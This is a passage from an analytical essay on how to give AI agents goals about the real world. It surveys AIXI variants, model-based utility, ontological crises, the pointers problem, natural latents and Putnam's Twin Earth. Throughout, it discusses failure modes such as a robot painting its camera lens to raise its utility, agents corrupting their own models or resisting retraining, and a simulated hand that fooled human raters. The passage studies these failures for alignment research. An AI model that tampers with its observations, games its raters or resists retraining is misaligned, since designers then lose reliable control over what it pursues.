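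The other method has the agent plan as if it would use its present model to choose all its later actions. Everitt and colleagues show that the agent then has no reason to influence its future models. It won't corrupt them or resist retraining, but it also has no reason to protect them from damage. Because it plans on a false assumption about itself, it may coordinate its actions badly over time, for example by starting a job that it abandons after retraining.

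This result requires a fixed reward function and a predictive model that affects the world only through the agent's actions. To solve the tampering problem, the reward function must also interpret the agent's beliefs correctly. Otherwise, the agent could seek out beliefs that the function misinterprets. Finally, some observations must reveal how the task is going. The grid meets this condition because the agent starts with a clear lens, and trying to tape on a fifth picture removes all the pictures. Keeping track of the real diamonds therefore helps the model predict what the agent will see afterward.

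### Agents that are part of their environment

A real robot's memory and model are physical parts of the world it is trying to predict. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) describes agents like this, which the environment computes and can modify. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) doubt that the most extreme version of this model is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little. They make a smaller change to AIXI and ask whether the modified agent can still learn.

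AIXI treats its actions as inputs from outside the world, like those of a person playing a video game. Wyeth and Hutter's variant, joint AIXI, instead predicts actions and observations together, as one sequence that a single set of rules might have produced. Its choices, like AIXI's, are not computable, so none of its hypotheses describes them correctly. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* similarly points out that when AIXI's world contains a second AIXI, the true environment is outside the first one's hypotheses, so theorems that assume otherwise don't apply.

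Wyeth and Hutter test joint AIXI's predictions in a simple environment that returns each action, 0 or 1, as the next reward. They prove that for some endless series of actions, the probability joint AIXI assigns to the whole run of correct copies shrinks to zero. AIXI, by contrast, always assigns that run at least the prior weight of the copying environment. Joint AIXI also uses the actions as evidence about which rules produced the sequence, so some series of actions can keep misleading it.

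Joint AIXI's probabilities for the next symbol, like AIXI's, can add up to less than 1. If it rescales them to add up to 1, then in any deterministic environment that never stops, its probability for the correct next observation approaches 1, whatever actions the agent takes. It is not known whether rescaling also fixes its predictions in random environments. It is also not known whether joint AIXI would ever choose the actions that make the original version's predictions fail, since the proof has an adversary choose them.

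The failure Wyeth and Hutter prove is a mistake rather than self-deception, since joint AIXI gains nothing from its bad predictions. But it undermines the defense against deliberate self-deception, because a robot that scores plans by its present model will leave its memory alone only if that model correctly predicts what the deletion would do. Wyeth and Hutter favor reflective AIXI, whose hypotheses include machines as powerful as itself and so can describe its own behavior. This design still assumes unlimited computing power, and they consider it unclear how such an agent would treat the chance to improve itself.

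## How is a value attached to a model that is not known in advance?

A designer can define a utility function on observations before the agent has learned anything, because the set of possible observation sequences stays the same however often the agent replaces its model (de Blanc, 2011, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*). But a designer who wants a robot to value gold has to define utility on a model that doesn't exist yet.

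Hibbard distinguishes three cases. If the designer knows the environment completely, as in chess, the model can be part of the agent from the start, with utility defined directly on its states. If the designer knows nothing about the environment, a model-based utility function is impossible. Hibbard thinks observation-based utility is hardly more workable in this case. To rely on a reward, the designer must know that rewards from the environment reliably indicate what the agent should do, and to write a test on observations, the designer must know what those observations will mean.

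The physical world falls between these extremes. Designers know that it contains people, buildings and metals, but they can't write out a full model of it. Hibbard proposes putting a description in the utility function and matching it to some structure in the model once the agent has learned one. This matching is called "binding". The description could include text, images, sounds or mathematics. For a person, it might combine a name and address with photographs. Hibbard assumes that the utility function includes an algorithm for binding, but doesn't explain how it would work.

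### What a description has to pick out

In Hibbard's world of three switches, the sensors show s and v, and the utility function refers to "the environment variable that is not observed". This phrase identifies r only if the model represents r as a separate variable. A model that stored the whole state as one number from 0 to 7 would have no such variable. The algorithm also has to distinguish the environment's variables from the agent's own, such as its guess, and work out which ones the sensors show. Exactly one environment variable must then be left over. Hibbard acknowledges that a learned model might contain no unobserved variable, or several.

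A unique match can still be wrong. Suppose the model stores n, the opposite of r, instead of r. With a few negations added to the rules, it predicts exactly the same observations, so no observation could distinguish the two models. The description now fits n, so the agent guesses the opposite of r at every step and expects full utility for it. Hibbard's agent avoids this mistake only because the negations make the program longer, which lowers its prior weight. The match therefore depends on the prior as well as on the description.

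### Four ways to miss the gold

Suppose the prospecting robot's description of gold consists of some photographs and the words "heavy yellow metal". If the robot trained where there is no gold, its model may contain nothing that fits. Hibbard says the agent may then fail, or keep learning in case it finds a match later. An algorithm that always returned the closest fit would be worse, since the robot might collect brass screws instead of gold.

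A match can also be missing because the model is too detailed. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an encyclopedia article on AI alignment, describes a hypothetical agent meant to turn as much matter as possible into diamond. Diamond has a seemingly precise definition, carbon in which each atom bonds to four others, but the designers may not know what carbon is ultimately made of, or may know and still be unable to find it in the agent's model. The article predicts that the second problem will arise long before the agent discovers any new physics, because the agent will find more efficient ways to represent diamond.

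The description might instead fit several things, such as nuggets, gold plating and gold dissolved in seawater. Averaging over the candidates is risky. If the robot gives half its weight to dissolved gold, and seawater is much easier to collect than nuggets, it may spend all its time collecting seawater. Arbital compares such cases to the question of whether a chimpanzee is a person, which is partly a question about what to value. It recommends that the agent ask its programmers. But the agent must then match the description "programmers" to something in its model, which can fail in the same ways.

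A third failure is to match "gold" to part of the sensor. One of Arbital's suggestions is to identify diamonds as the causes of pictures of diamonds. But a picture of gold has many causes, including the metal, the light it reflects and the electric charge on the camera's chip. If "gold" is matched to the charge, the robot can again raise its utility by painting the lens. The utility function is then world-directed in form, but the robot behaves as if it valued yellow images.

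Whether the designer's examples can prevent this depends on how varied they are. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, study how to infer what people value from their feedback. They treat a person's rating as a weighted sum of the features that the person believes are present. In the robot's case, let y be 1 if the image is yellow and g be 1 if there is gold:

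rating = w_y · y + w_g · g

If yellow and gold always occur together in the examples, the ratings determine only the sum of the two weights. A designer who cares only about gold and one who cares only about yellow would give identical ratings. A single example that the designer recognizes as paint, with y = 1 and g = 0, determines w_y and so distinguishes the two cases. But if the designer mistakes the paint for gold and rates it highly, the designer will seem to value paint. Lang and Forré propose modeling what the person believed, so that the AI can attribute the rating to gold. They cite an experiment in which evaluators watching a video rewarded a simulated robot hand for grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball.

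Finally, a good match may become wrong as the robot learns more. Suppose the robot's first model has a category for yellow metal, which a later model splits into gold and a look-alike. The old description may now fit both. If the robot had stored only the category's number, that number might now refer to a different category, such as gravel. Arbital suggests rerunning the matching program whenever the model changes, which works only if the program finds gold every time.

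A commenter on Arbital's page thinks much of this problem is an artifact of the diamond example, which leads designers to want to specify a world model by hand. The commenter argues that whatever process first taught the agent what a "programmer" is could teach it again under a new physical theory. This is a good reason to learn the match instead of fixing it in advance, but the learning process would still have to choose the metal over the camera chip, both initially and under the new theory.

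### Models chosen for their predictions

The online debate over Mennen's proposal produced a more basic objection. An agent selects its models for how well they predict observations, so they may not keep the distinctions its utility function needs. If the agent's hypotheses include the true environment, as AIXI's do in a computable world, it can learn a model with all the relevant detail except differences that no observation could reveal. But an agent in a world at least as complex as itself has only approximations, and one that predicts images very well can still be very inaccurate about the amount of gold.

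This could happen under Hibbard's rule for choosing models, because the history's probability has to double for each extra bit of program length. Suppose that one yellow nugget in ten is a look-alike, that only an assay can tell, and that representing the difference adds 50 bits to the model. The first assay of a nugget is equally hard to predict with or without those bits. They help with the second, because a model that represents composition predicts the same result again, while one that doesn't goes back to the 90% base rate. The average saving per nugget is

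0.9 · log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 · log₂(1/0.1) ≈ 0.47 bits

The robot therefore switches to the longer model after about 107 nuggets have each been assayed twice. If it assayed each nugget only once, it would keep the shorter model forever, and "gold" could bind only to yellow metal.

A good approximation gets the utility nearly right for some goals, such as keeping a room near a certain temperature, but not for this one. The two models agree about almost every image, but a nugget is worth 1 if it is gold and 0 if it isn't.

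A better answer is to make the distinction matter for prediction. The training utility could reward repeated assays, or the designer could penalize errors about assay results more heavily than errors about color. Either way, the designer has to know in advance which test is relevant. Selecting models for the utility they predict would be a mistake, because the robot would then favor models in which it already has plenty of gold.

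*Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) sorts the hidden states of learned world models into six roles, which determine what a state retains and discards. These roles include predicting what will happen and representing what persists or what the agent can control, but none is to keep track of what someone values. By contrast, Aronowitz (2024) argues in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* that some of a person's values lie in how they divide up the possibilities, before they assign a value to any of them. Aronowitz gives the example of Masha, who has given up her religious upbringing but still plans lunch by asking whether to have meat or dairy. If Aronowitz is right, human concepts may already contain distinctions that a purely predictive model would drop.

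### Translating an old utility function

De Blanc assumes that the designer has already defined utility on a model that people can understand, and asks what should happen when the agent replaces it. The method constructs a map φ from new states to old ones. The map can be uncertain, so φ(t | s) is the probability that the new state s corresponds to the old state t. The translated utility is an average:

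U_new(s) = the sum, over every old state t, of φ(t | s) · U_old(t)

To find φ, a program constructs a second map, from old states to new ones, and adjusts both maps so that each model can simulate the other as closely as possible. For example, it translates a new state into the old model, predicts the result of an action there, and translates that result back. The answer should be close to the new model's direct prediction. Corresponding states should also produce similar observations. The program measures each mismatch by its Kullback–Leibler divergence, which quantifies how much one probability distribution differs from another, and tries to minimize the total.

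De Blanc tests this on an agent in a corridor. The agent can move left or right and can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. It believes the corridor has four squares, then learns it has five. The table shows the best map from ten runs of the program, with figures rounded. The last column adds a different goal for comparison.

| New square | Corresponding old square | Utility if the goal was the right end | Utility if the goal was old square 3 |
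|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent still heads for the right end, as most people would expect. The other goal has no equally obvious translation, but the map gives a reasonable one.

The method is less helpful when the old model left something out. If the robot's old model had one state for yellow metal and its new model has separate states for gold and the look-alike, both new states may map to the old one and get its full utility. This follows the old utility function, even though the designer wanted gold. The robot might also start valuing the look-alike if the old model already had separate states for gold and a perfect look-alike. De Blanc requires φ to depend only on the structure of the models, not on their labels, so a map that swaps the two metals fits just as well as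 the correct one.

De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models. It also doesn't cover continuous models, new sensors, or time steps of a different length.

### A utility for every program

De Blanc suggests that a program could translate the utility function to every model in the agent's prior before anyone turns the agent on. The agent would then never face a model without a utility. Mennen's proposal also needs a function of this kind.

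According to Arbital, such a function is hard to write because no general rule leads from a program that predicts a webcam's output to the number of diamonds in the world. In an extreme case, the program might simulate a universe in which a superintelligent civilization works out what the webcam will show. The utility function would then have to decode that civilization's thoughts to count the real diamonds.

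A designer could avoid having to find the valued objects in an unfamiliar model by allowing only hypotheses in which those objects are easy to identify. Arbital describes a version of AIXI that considers only universes made of classical atoms, where counting diamonds is simple. Our universe is not made of classical atoms, so the agent's best explanation of quantum experiments would be an enormous computer, built from classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and determines what the agent's webcam shows. The agent would then try to make diamonds in the imaginary classical universe that contains this computer.

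Allowing other hypotheses but giving them a constant utility doesn't help. Suppose the robot assigns 99% probability to models in which its utility function doesn't identify anything as gold, and 1% to an outdated model in which it does. Every plan has the same utility under the first group, so the robot chooses between plans using only the outdated model.

Arbital's compromise is a language for hypotheses that is very general but still lets a designer look up causes and categories. Dynamic Bayesian networks are one candidate, because a matching program could search them for the cause of an image. But if the network that predicts best works by simulating another program, the gold will again be hidden inside that program.

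### The designer's own model

The description of gold also comes from a model, the designer's mental model. *The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth, 2020) argues that human values are functions of hidden variables in human models of the world, such as trees, cars and the happiness of strangers.

An AI that tries to help will predict poorly if it plans with the human's model. If it uses a better model, the variables that the human cares about may not exist in it. Wentworth's example is a person who values the happiness of ghosts. The problem resembles de Blanc's, but here the two models belong to different agents, and the AI can't inspect the human's model directly.

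Asking people to rank outcomes doesn't solve the problem. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows people pictures from possible worlds. The people rank a world low if its news shows mass graves, but they don't notice a genocide that isn't in the pictures. The AI may conclude that they want genocides kept out of the news. A prospecting robot that learned from its designer's reactions to photographs could similarly learn to hide the look-alikes.

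Demski (2021), in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, doubts that the AI should look for the best available translation, since even the best one may be bad. In Demski's example, people treat depression as a single hidden condition, but it may be a cluster of symptoms that reinforce one another. An AI that understood the cluster might have no variable for depression. Demski would have it use models that, by people's own standards, track what they care about, rather than go back to their cruder model or settle for convincing them that depression has been cured. People can trust an expert psychiatrist's judgment of depression over their own, just as a gold buyer can trust an assayer. This standard allows the AI to know more than the people it helps, but those people need sound views about whom to trust.

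### When two models must share a variable

Some hidden variables are easier to translate from one agent's model to another's than others. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two agents that make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world but may explain them with different hidden variables. They ask when the first agent can be sure that its hidden variable is a function of the second agent's, whichever one the second agent uses.

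Suppose the two observables are chips from opposite ends of a metal bar, and the first agent's variable is the bar's composition. The variable has to meet two conditions:

- **Mediation:** once the agent knows the composition, one chip provides no further information about the other.
- **Redundancy:** either chip alone is enough to determine the composition.

A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. The second agent's variable must also satisfy mediation, so it has to carry all the information that the chips share. This includes the composition, because redundancy means that each chip determines it, so the second agent's variable must determine the composition too. Redundancy is necessary for this result. The second agent could use the first chip as its hidden variable, since that chip accounts for everything the two have in common. The composition is then a function of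 the second agent's variable only if the first chip alone determines it. The same argument applies if the agent uses the second chip.

The theorem allows for some error. Suppose gold and the look-alike are equally likely, and a test of either chip is right 99% of the time. One test then leaves about 0.08 bits of uncertainty about the composition. If both agents' variables satisfy mediation exactly, the second agent's variable leaves at most twice as much, or about 0.16 bits, compared with 1 bit for someone who knows nothing about the bar.

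This partly answers the objection about models chosen for prediction. A model that correctly predicts both chips and explains why they agree must include the composition. But the guarantee doesn't cover a robot that never models such tests, or a perfect look-alike, which would pass all of them. Natural latents also don't always exist. In the exact case, they exist only if the two observables share some feature that each one fully determines and are independent once that feature is known. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) criticizes work on the subject for having too few good examples and connecting the mathematics only loosely to different kinds of concepts.

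Even when a natural latent exists, the theorem doesn't identify it. Wentworth and Lorell note that agents who want to communicate still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents. A designer could know that the robot's model contains the composition of every bar without knowing where in the model to find it.

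## Do utilities defined on a model refer to anything beyond it?

In the world of three switches, the agent earns utility when its guess matches the hidden switch r. Hibbard notes that the formula compares the guess with r′, a variable in the agent's model, and not with the switch itself. He considers it impossible to compute utility from the actual environment.

The remark seems to be a large concession, because Hibbard wanted a utility function about the world and may instead have written one about the contents of the agent's memory. If so, the robot that was meant to value gold actually values a high number in whichever part of its model is labeled "gold".

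### Can an agent maximize something it never observes?

Tim Tyler, whom Hibbard thanks in his paper, thought that a utility function can't refer to anything beyond the agent's model. In an online comment, he objected to Dewey's term "observation-utility maximizer" because it implies a contrast with agents that maximize something unobserved, which in his view no agent can do. He thought a utility function can depend on the sensory input the agent expects and on the agent's own internal state.

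A sceptic can support this by arguing that whatever causes the robot to act must already be inside it. If two worlds leave the robot with the same memory, it acts the same way in both, so the difference between them doesn't affect its decision. The lemma that rewrites world utilities as history utilities also seems to support the sceptic, since it reproduces the agent's choices without mentioning the world.

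The sceptic is right about what moves the robot, but a calculation can be about something that takes no part in it. When a surveyor calculates a mountain's height from angles in a notebook, the result is wrong if the mountain is actually higher.

Another problem with the sceptic's argument is that it would rule out planning agents that maximize a utility over their observations. An agent that plans to see yellow has to evaluate images it has not yet received, and it can represent them only in its model, as it does the buried gold. If calculating a utility from a model made it a utility about the model, this agent's utility would also be about its model rather than its observations.

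Predicting tomorrow's image still differs from inferring a hidden state, because the agent will see the image, which may contradict its prediction. It never sees the hidden state directly, though that state often affects what it sees later. In Hibbard's world, v takes the value that r had one step earlier, so the agent can normally use the second sensor to check its last guess. Suppose the agent covers its sensors for a while, guesses that r is true, then uncovers them and sees that v is false. It now knows that it guessed wrong and would have guessed better if it had kept looking.

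The agent can never detect some of its errors. Suppose it covers both sensors for three steps, and the rare random flip hits s on the first step, the third, and the fourth, when the sensors are uncovered again. The first flip changes s on the first step, r on the second and v on the third. The other two flips cancel its later effects, so from the fourth step on, every switch has the value it would have had with no flips. An agent that assumed no flips guessed r wrongly on the second step and will never find out. This sequence is possible, though only about a millionth as likely as no flips.

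Calling that guess wrong means comparing it with the switch, which makes sense only if r′ stands for the switch. The variable's name can't establish that it does, since, as Hibbard himself notes, the model behaves the same way whatever its variables are called.

In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth finds the same difficulty in people. A person wants others to be happy, not just to believe that they are, yet "happy" is a concept in that person's model. Wentworth also points out that distinguishing an estimate of a variable from its real value assumes that the variable corresponds to something. The surveyor's reply therefore needs an account of what makes a model about one thing rather than another.

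### Twin Earth

In *The meaning of 'meaning'*, the philosopher Hilary Putnam (1975) argues that what a word applies to doesn't depend only on the speaker's state of mind. He imagines Twin Earth, a planet almost exactly like ours, except that the liquid in its seas and lakes is not H₂O but a compound with a long chemical formula, which he shortens to XYZ. The inhabitants call it "water", and at normal temperatures and pressures nobody can tell it from ours. In 1750, before chemists on either planet could have discovered the difference, a man named Oscar lives on Earth and an exact duplicate of him lives on Twin Earth. They have the same thoughts and feelings when they say "water", but Putnam argues that Oscar's word applies to H₂O and his duplicate's to XYZ.

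In Putnam's explanation, a speaker points to a glass and uses "water" to mean whatever is the same liquid as this, assuming that the glass contains what people usually call "water". If it turns out to contain gin, the speaker withdraws the definition. Scientists may need a long time to find out which liquids count as the same. An Earth speaker who called XYZ "water" in 1750 would have been mistaken, even though nobody could have pointed out the mistake for another fifty years or so.

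The story also works with one ignorant person instead of a whole planet of them. Putnam admits that he can't tell an elm from a beech and has the same concept of both, but his word "elm" still applies only to elms, as it does when anyone else uses it.

Putnam calls a psychological state narrow if being in it doesn't require anything outside the person to exist, and wide if it does. Jealousy in the ordinary sense is wide, because being jealous of someone requires that they exist. Philosophers now apply the terms to the content of thoughts as well. The two Oscars' thoughts about "water" have the same narrow content, which depends only on what is inside each man, but different wide content, which also depends on his surroundings. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language* defines externalism as the view that content depends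 on the external world, and internalism as the view that it depends only on properties of the body, such as the brain.

Suppose two prospecting robots run the same code, but one trains where all the yellow metal is gold and the other where it is all a perfect look-alike. They receive the same images, learn the same model and store the same numbers. They therefore value the same thing in the narrow sense, but in the wide sense one values gold and the other values the look-alike. If the wide sense is the right one, the second robot makes no mistake when it fills its hopper with the look-alike, because that is what it values. It is still misaligned with its designer, who wanted gold, even though it is internally identical to an aligned robot.

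### Programs are not worlds

Mennen's utility function U takes the environment program and the agent's actions as inputs. If a single program represents both gold and a perfect look-alike, with a variable for heavy yellow metal but none for composition, U has the same inputs in both cases and can't assign gold a higher utility. If each metal has its own program, U can assign gold a higher utility even though the two programs produce the same observations.

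The same freedom lets U assign different values to two descriptions of the same world. Suppose a program q stores a 1 in a certain memory cell when the robot has gold, while q* stores a 0 there, with the rest of its code adjusted to compensate. The programs differ only in notation, but a utility function that reads the cell will give them opposite values.

This can affect what the robot does. Suppose digging is certain to yield gold, resting is certain to yield none, and q and q* are the only hypotheses. If they have the same length, they have the same weight, and each action scores

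(1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5

When q and q* have equal weight, the robot is indifferent between digging and resting, and no observation can change that. If q* is five bits longer, it has 1/32 of the weight of q, so digging scores 32/33, or about 0.97, and resting scores about 0.03. A preference for short programs therefore limits the influence of an alternative written in clumsy notation, but not of one that is as short as q.

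Treating programs as worlds is therefore a mistake, because one program can fit several worlds and several programs can describe the same world. U is a function of worlds only if it gives the same value to all programs that describe the same world, so someone has to choose a rule for when two programs do. The table compares three possible rules.

| Two programs describe the same world if | Two notations for one world | Gold and a perfect look-alike |
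|---|---|---|
| Their code is identical | Wrongly separated | Separated if they have different programs |
| They print the same observations for all actions | Merged | Merged |
| Relabeling the internal states of one gives the other | Merged | Merged if their programs are mirror images, otherwise separated |

The second rule is close to Kosoy's, which attaches rewards only to differences that show up in observations. The relabeling rule merges q with q*, and it can keep two programs apart if they differ in their inner workings. But it can't separate the gold program from the look-alike program if they differ only in which metal is labeled 0 and which is labeled 1, because relabeling turns one into the other. A rule that separated them would have to assume that one label means gold, which is the fact we were trying to explain.

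### Contact and selection

Putnam's story suggests that contact with samples could fix what a model refers to. The robot's variable would stand for the metal that caused its yellow images during training. This gives the twin robots different values and explains how a robot can be wrong. If someone moves the first robot to the look-alike site overnight, it still values gold, so it collects the wrong metal.

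Contact with samples doesn't settle which link in the causal chain counts, the metal or the camera chip, and the samples can also be mixed. Putnam's appeal to what most of the samples are would pick out gold if nine in ten training nuggets were gold, but neither candidate if only half were. The philosopher David Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, accepts that a term may refer equally to two candidates when both fit about as well. He considers this moderate indeterminacy undeniable and not especially alarming, though a designer who wants gold may be more concerned.

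The robot also needs a standard for what counts as the same metal as the samples, such as "same element" or "same color and weight". Putnam can rely on speakers who want the standard that science eventually supports. A robot whose model has no variable for composition has no such aim unless its designer builds one in. It might instead defer to experts, as Putnam does with elms, and value whatever assayers call gold, but then something would have to determine what its word "assayers" refers to.

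Another account, teleosemantics, explains what a representation stands for by what it was selected to do. On this view, a signal in a frog's brain stands for food because such signals led the frog's ancestors to food and so helped them survive. A frog that snaps at a plastic pellet misrepresents it, even though the pellet caused the signal. The account therefore handles some errors better than a simple causal theory.

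Hibbard's agent selects among models, and a variable survives if it improves the model's predictions enough to justify the length it adds. On a strict reading, the function of r′ is therefore to predict the sensor readings, as the sceptic suspected. A more generous reading includes tracking r in that function, because r′ predicts the readings by tracking r. The same question arises for the frog. If every small dark moving thing in its ancestors' pond was a fly, natural selection gives no reason to say that the signal means "fly" rather than "small dark moving thing".

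The designer can add a round of selection by building many robots, assaying what they bring back and scrapping any that return with an ordinary look-alike. The remaining robots were kept because they found gold, not just yellow metal, so on this account their variables stand for gold. Selection doesn't help with a perfect look-alike, because no assay could distinguish the robots that bring it back from those that bring back gold.

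### Structure alone

The structure a model shares with the world might determine what the model refers to, without any appeal to the robot's past. *The Pointers Problem* observes that the concept "tree" picks out a pattern that occurs in many places. An alien with a very different model of the world could still notice that examining one tree provides information about others. On a purely structural account, a model refers to whatever in the world shares its pattern of relations.

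Philosophers of science have argued about this question for a century. Bertrand Russell held in 1927 that science reveals only the structure of the unobserved world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* explains the Ramsey sentence, a later way to make this idea precise. To form one, we keep a theory's words for observable things, replace each word for something unobservable with a variable, and add the claim that something exists to fill each variable's place. A robot's theory of gold might become "there is a property X such that things with X look yellow, feel heavy and pass an assay".

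The mathematician M. H. A. Newman objected in 1928 that such claims are nearly empty. In mathematics, a relation is any set of pairs, triples or larger groups of things. Given enough things, some relation among them always has the required structure, so someone who claims only that such a relation exists is claiming only something about how many things there are.

Hibbard's switches show how easy structure is to find. Leave out the random flips. The model then says that s becomes (r xor v), r becomes the previous s, and v becomes the previous r. The days of the week obey these rules:

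- S is true on Monday, Wednesday, Thursday and Friday.
- R is true on Tuesday, Thursday, Friday and Saturday.
- V is true on Wednesday, Friday, Saturday and Sunday.

On Thursday, for example, S and R are true and V is false. By the rules, all three will be true on Friday, and they are. If each step is one day, the agent's model correctly describes the calendar.

Its sensors rule out the calendar because they show two of the switches, not the day of the week. But holding the observable part fixed helps less than one might expect. William Demopoulos and Michael Friedman argued in 1985 that if a theory is consistent and all its observational consequences are true, its Ramsey sentence is also true, provided the world contains the right number of things. They concluded that Russell's view collapses into strict empiricism, under which theories with the same observational consequences are equally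 true.

The same collapse would defeat Hibbard's proposal for agents, because an agent's utility would depend only on its actions and observations. In the earlier example, three flips canceled out while the sensors were covered. One assignment of values to the switches includes those flips and another has none. Both obey the model's rules, which allow flips, and both fit every observation. If r′ refers to whatever makes the model true, both assignments qualify, and there is no fact about whether the agent's guess was wrong.

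### Putnam's permutation

Putnam later used a different argument to show that the truth of our sentences doesn't settle what our words refer to. Suppose a cat is on a mat and a cherry is on a tree. If "cat" referred to cherries and "mat" referred to trees, "a cat is on a mat" would still be true. Putnam chose what the words refer to in other possible situations so that the sentence keeps its usual truth value in all of them.

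A similar trick works with the three switches. The table gives the usual interpretation of the model and a permuted one. The meaning of "on" must also change to compensate for the permutation.

| In the model | Usual interpretation | Permuted interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| s′ | Switch s | Switch r |
| r′ | Switch r | Switch v |
| v′ | Switch v | Switch s |
| "on" | The switch is on | The switch that this one replaces is on |

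Under the permuted interpretation, "r′ is on" is a statement about switch v. It means that r, the switch that v replaces, is on, so it is still true exactly when r is on. If we reinterpret the model's other terms in the same way, every statement in the model keeps its truth value.

This should be a bigger problem for a theory of reference than for a designer. The utility function refers to a different switch under each interpretation, but the agent gets the same utility for the same guess in every possible situation. By contrast, when the model stored the opposite of r and the utility function read it as r, the agent guessed wrong at every step. A designer needs to rule out interpretations that change when the goal counts as achieved, and a fully compensated permutation doesn't change that.

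### What else could fix the reference

Lewis finds it incredible that an ideal theory could never be false, and concludes that something besides the truth of our theories must constrain reference. A description can fix what a new word refers to if the words in the description already refer to things. For example, a detective can introduce the name "Jack the Ripper" for whoever committed certain murders. This method can't work for the whole language at once, because no words would already have a reference. A robot's description of gold can pick out gold in the same way, provided that its sensors or its designer's words are already connected to the world.

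Putnam replies to any proposed constraint on reference that it is just more theory, as open to reinterpretation as the rest. If we say that words refer to the things that cause us to use them, he answers that the word "cause" can be reinterpreted too. Lewis responds that an interpretation has to obey the constraint itself, not just make a statement of the constraint come out true. For example, an interpreter could give a strange meaning to the phrase "the cause of my yellow images" in the robot's code, but light travels from the nugget to the lens whether or not any code describes it.

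Lewis prefers to constrain the things referred to, so that words refer where possible to collections based on real similarities. Most collections are arbitrary, like his example of the object made up of the coffee in his cup, the ink in a sentence, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe. The distinction is a matter of degree. Silver things form a better class than metal things, which form a better class than green things. By this standard, "Tuesday, Thursday, Friday or Saturday" is a worse candidate for r′ than a physical switch.

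AIXI's preference for short programs resembles a mechanical version of this idea, but a program's length depends on the programming language, while Lewis's similarities belong to the world. A contrived language could have a one-word command for the sparrow and the shoe. Even Lewis's similarities give no basis for choosing between gold and a perfect look-alike if both are pure substances, because the two are equally natural.

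Other replies to Newman defend structure more directly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one that relies on predicates such as "extended", which apply to both observable and unobservable things. If these predicates keep their ordinary meaning, an arbitrary relation can no longer satisfy the theory. Demopoulos answers that the Ramsey sentence still amounts to a claim about observations and a claim about how many things there are. Some structural realists reject Newman's assumption that any set of pairs counts as a relation.

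Lutz (2017) argues in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!* that, on one reading, structural knowledge is far from trivial because it covers how things are related, though not which things they are. Votsis also denies, in *Is Structure Not Enough?*, that Newman showed structural claims to be uninformative, and suggests that we may not be able to hope for more.

Whether that is enough depends on the goal. Swapping the metals' labels makes no difference if the designer wants each bin to contain only one kind of metal, but it does if the designer wants the bins to contain gold. An ordinary look-alike differs from gold somewhere in the structure, because an assay gives different results. If the look-alike were perfect, only something outside the structure, such as the history of contact, could make the robot's goal about gold.

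### Utility without worlds

These problems come from asking which world a program describes. *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (Abram Demski, 2020) argues that an agent's preferences don't need to be defined over complete worlds. It rejects a view Demski calls reductive utility, which holds that each possible world is a full physical configuration of the universe and that utility is a computable function of that configuration. Under this view, a designer who cares about beauty would have to write a utility function that identifies beauty from a description of quarks.

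Demski starts from the agent instead. Its beliefs and preferences concern things it can think about, and tables and quarks have the same standing because the agent infers both from experience. He takes the mathematics from Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, who attached probability and utility to propositions. Their theory doesn't require complete worlds, which would be propositions so detailed that nothing could be added to them, and its standard version assumes that there are none.

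The main rule is that the utility of "X or Y", where both can't be true, is an average weighted by probability:

U(X or Y) = (P(X) · U(X) + P(Y) · U(Y)) / (P(X) + P(Y))

*The Logic of Decision* (Bolker, 1998) gives the corresponding condition on preferences, which is that someone who prefers A to B must rank "A or B" between them. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* (Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein, 2025) illustrates this with two museums. Someone who prefers one museum to the other should rank "one or the other" below a sure visit to the favorite and above a sure visit to the alternative.

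They contrast this with Leonard Savage's older framework, which requires preferences over every way of assigning consequences to states of the world. An agent would have to rank a plan that brings nuclear war if it rains and an alien attack if it doesn't, even if the agent considers the plan impossible. Savage also separates the agent's actions from the states it has beliefs about. In the Jeffrey–Bolker framework, "I will dig here" is a proposition like any other, and the agent can leave anything it thinks can't happen out of its ranking.

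This suits a robot that has never heard of chemical composition. It can give a utility of 0.9 to having yellow metal without settling what the metal is in every possible universe. Suppose it then learns that yellow metal may be either gold, with probability 0.9, or a look-alike, with probability 0.1. If the news is neither good nor bad in itself, the averaging rule requires

0.9 · U(gold) + 0.1 · U(look-alike) = 0.9

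Utilities of 1 and 0 satisfy the rule, as the designer would hope. So do 0.9 and 0.9, for a robot that doesn't care about composition, and 0.8 and 1.8, for one that prefers the look-alike. The rule keeps the robot consistent but doesn't determine which of these pairs matches what it valued all along.

Preferences don't fully separate beliefs from values in this framework either. Suppose the robot gives gold a utility of 1 and the look-alike 0, and is indifferent between some silver and a piece of yellow metal. It might think the metal has a 50% chance of being gold and value the silver at 0.5, or think the chance is 75% and value the silver at 0.75. Without further assumptions, both accounts can be extended to fit all its preferences. Herrmann and colleagues note that extra conditions, such as unbounded utility or direct comparisons of probability, make the probabilities unique.

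Demski's other argument uses an agent that gets 10 if it ever presses a button and −10 if it never does. No program can compute this utility from a complete record of the world, because it would search forever through a record with no press. Demski's agent needs only a probability that it will ever press the button, which it updates each day. A critical reviewer replies beneath Demski's post with a case in which a randomly chosen program controls the button and presses it when the program halts. One can compute the chance of a press by any given day, but not the chance that one ever comes. The reviewer also objects that Demski hasn't said what language the propositions belong to or how their utilities change with evidence. The reviewer later acknowledged that he had combined three separate points, about beliefs, utilities and computability.

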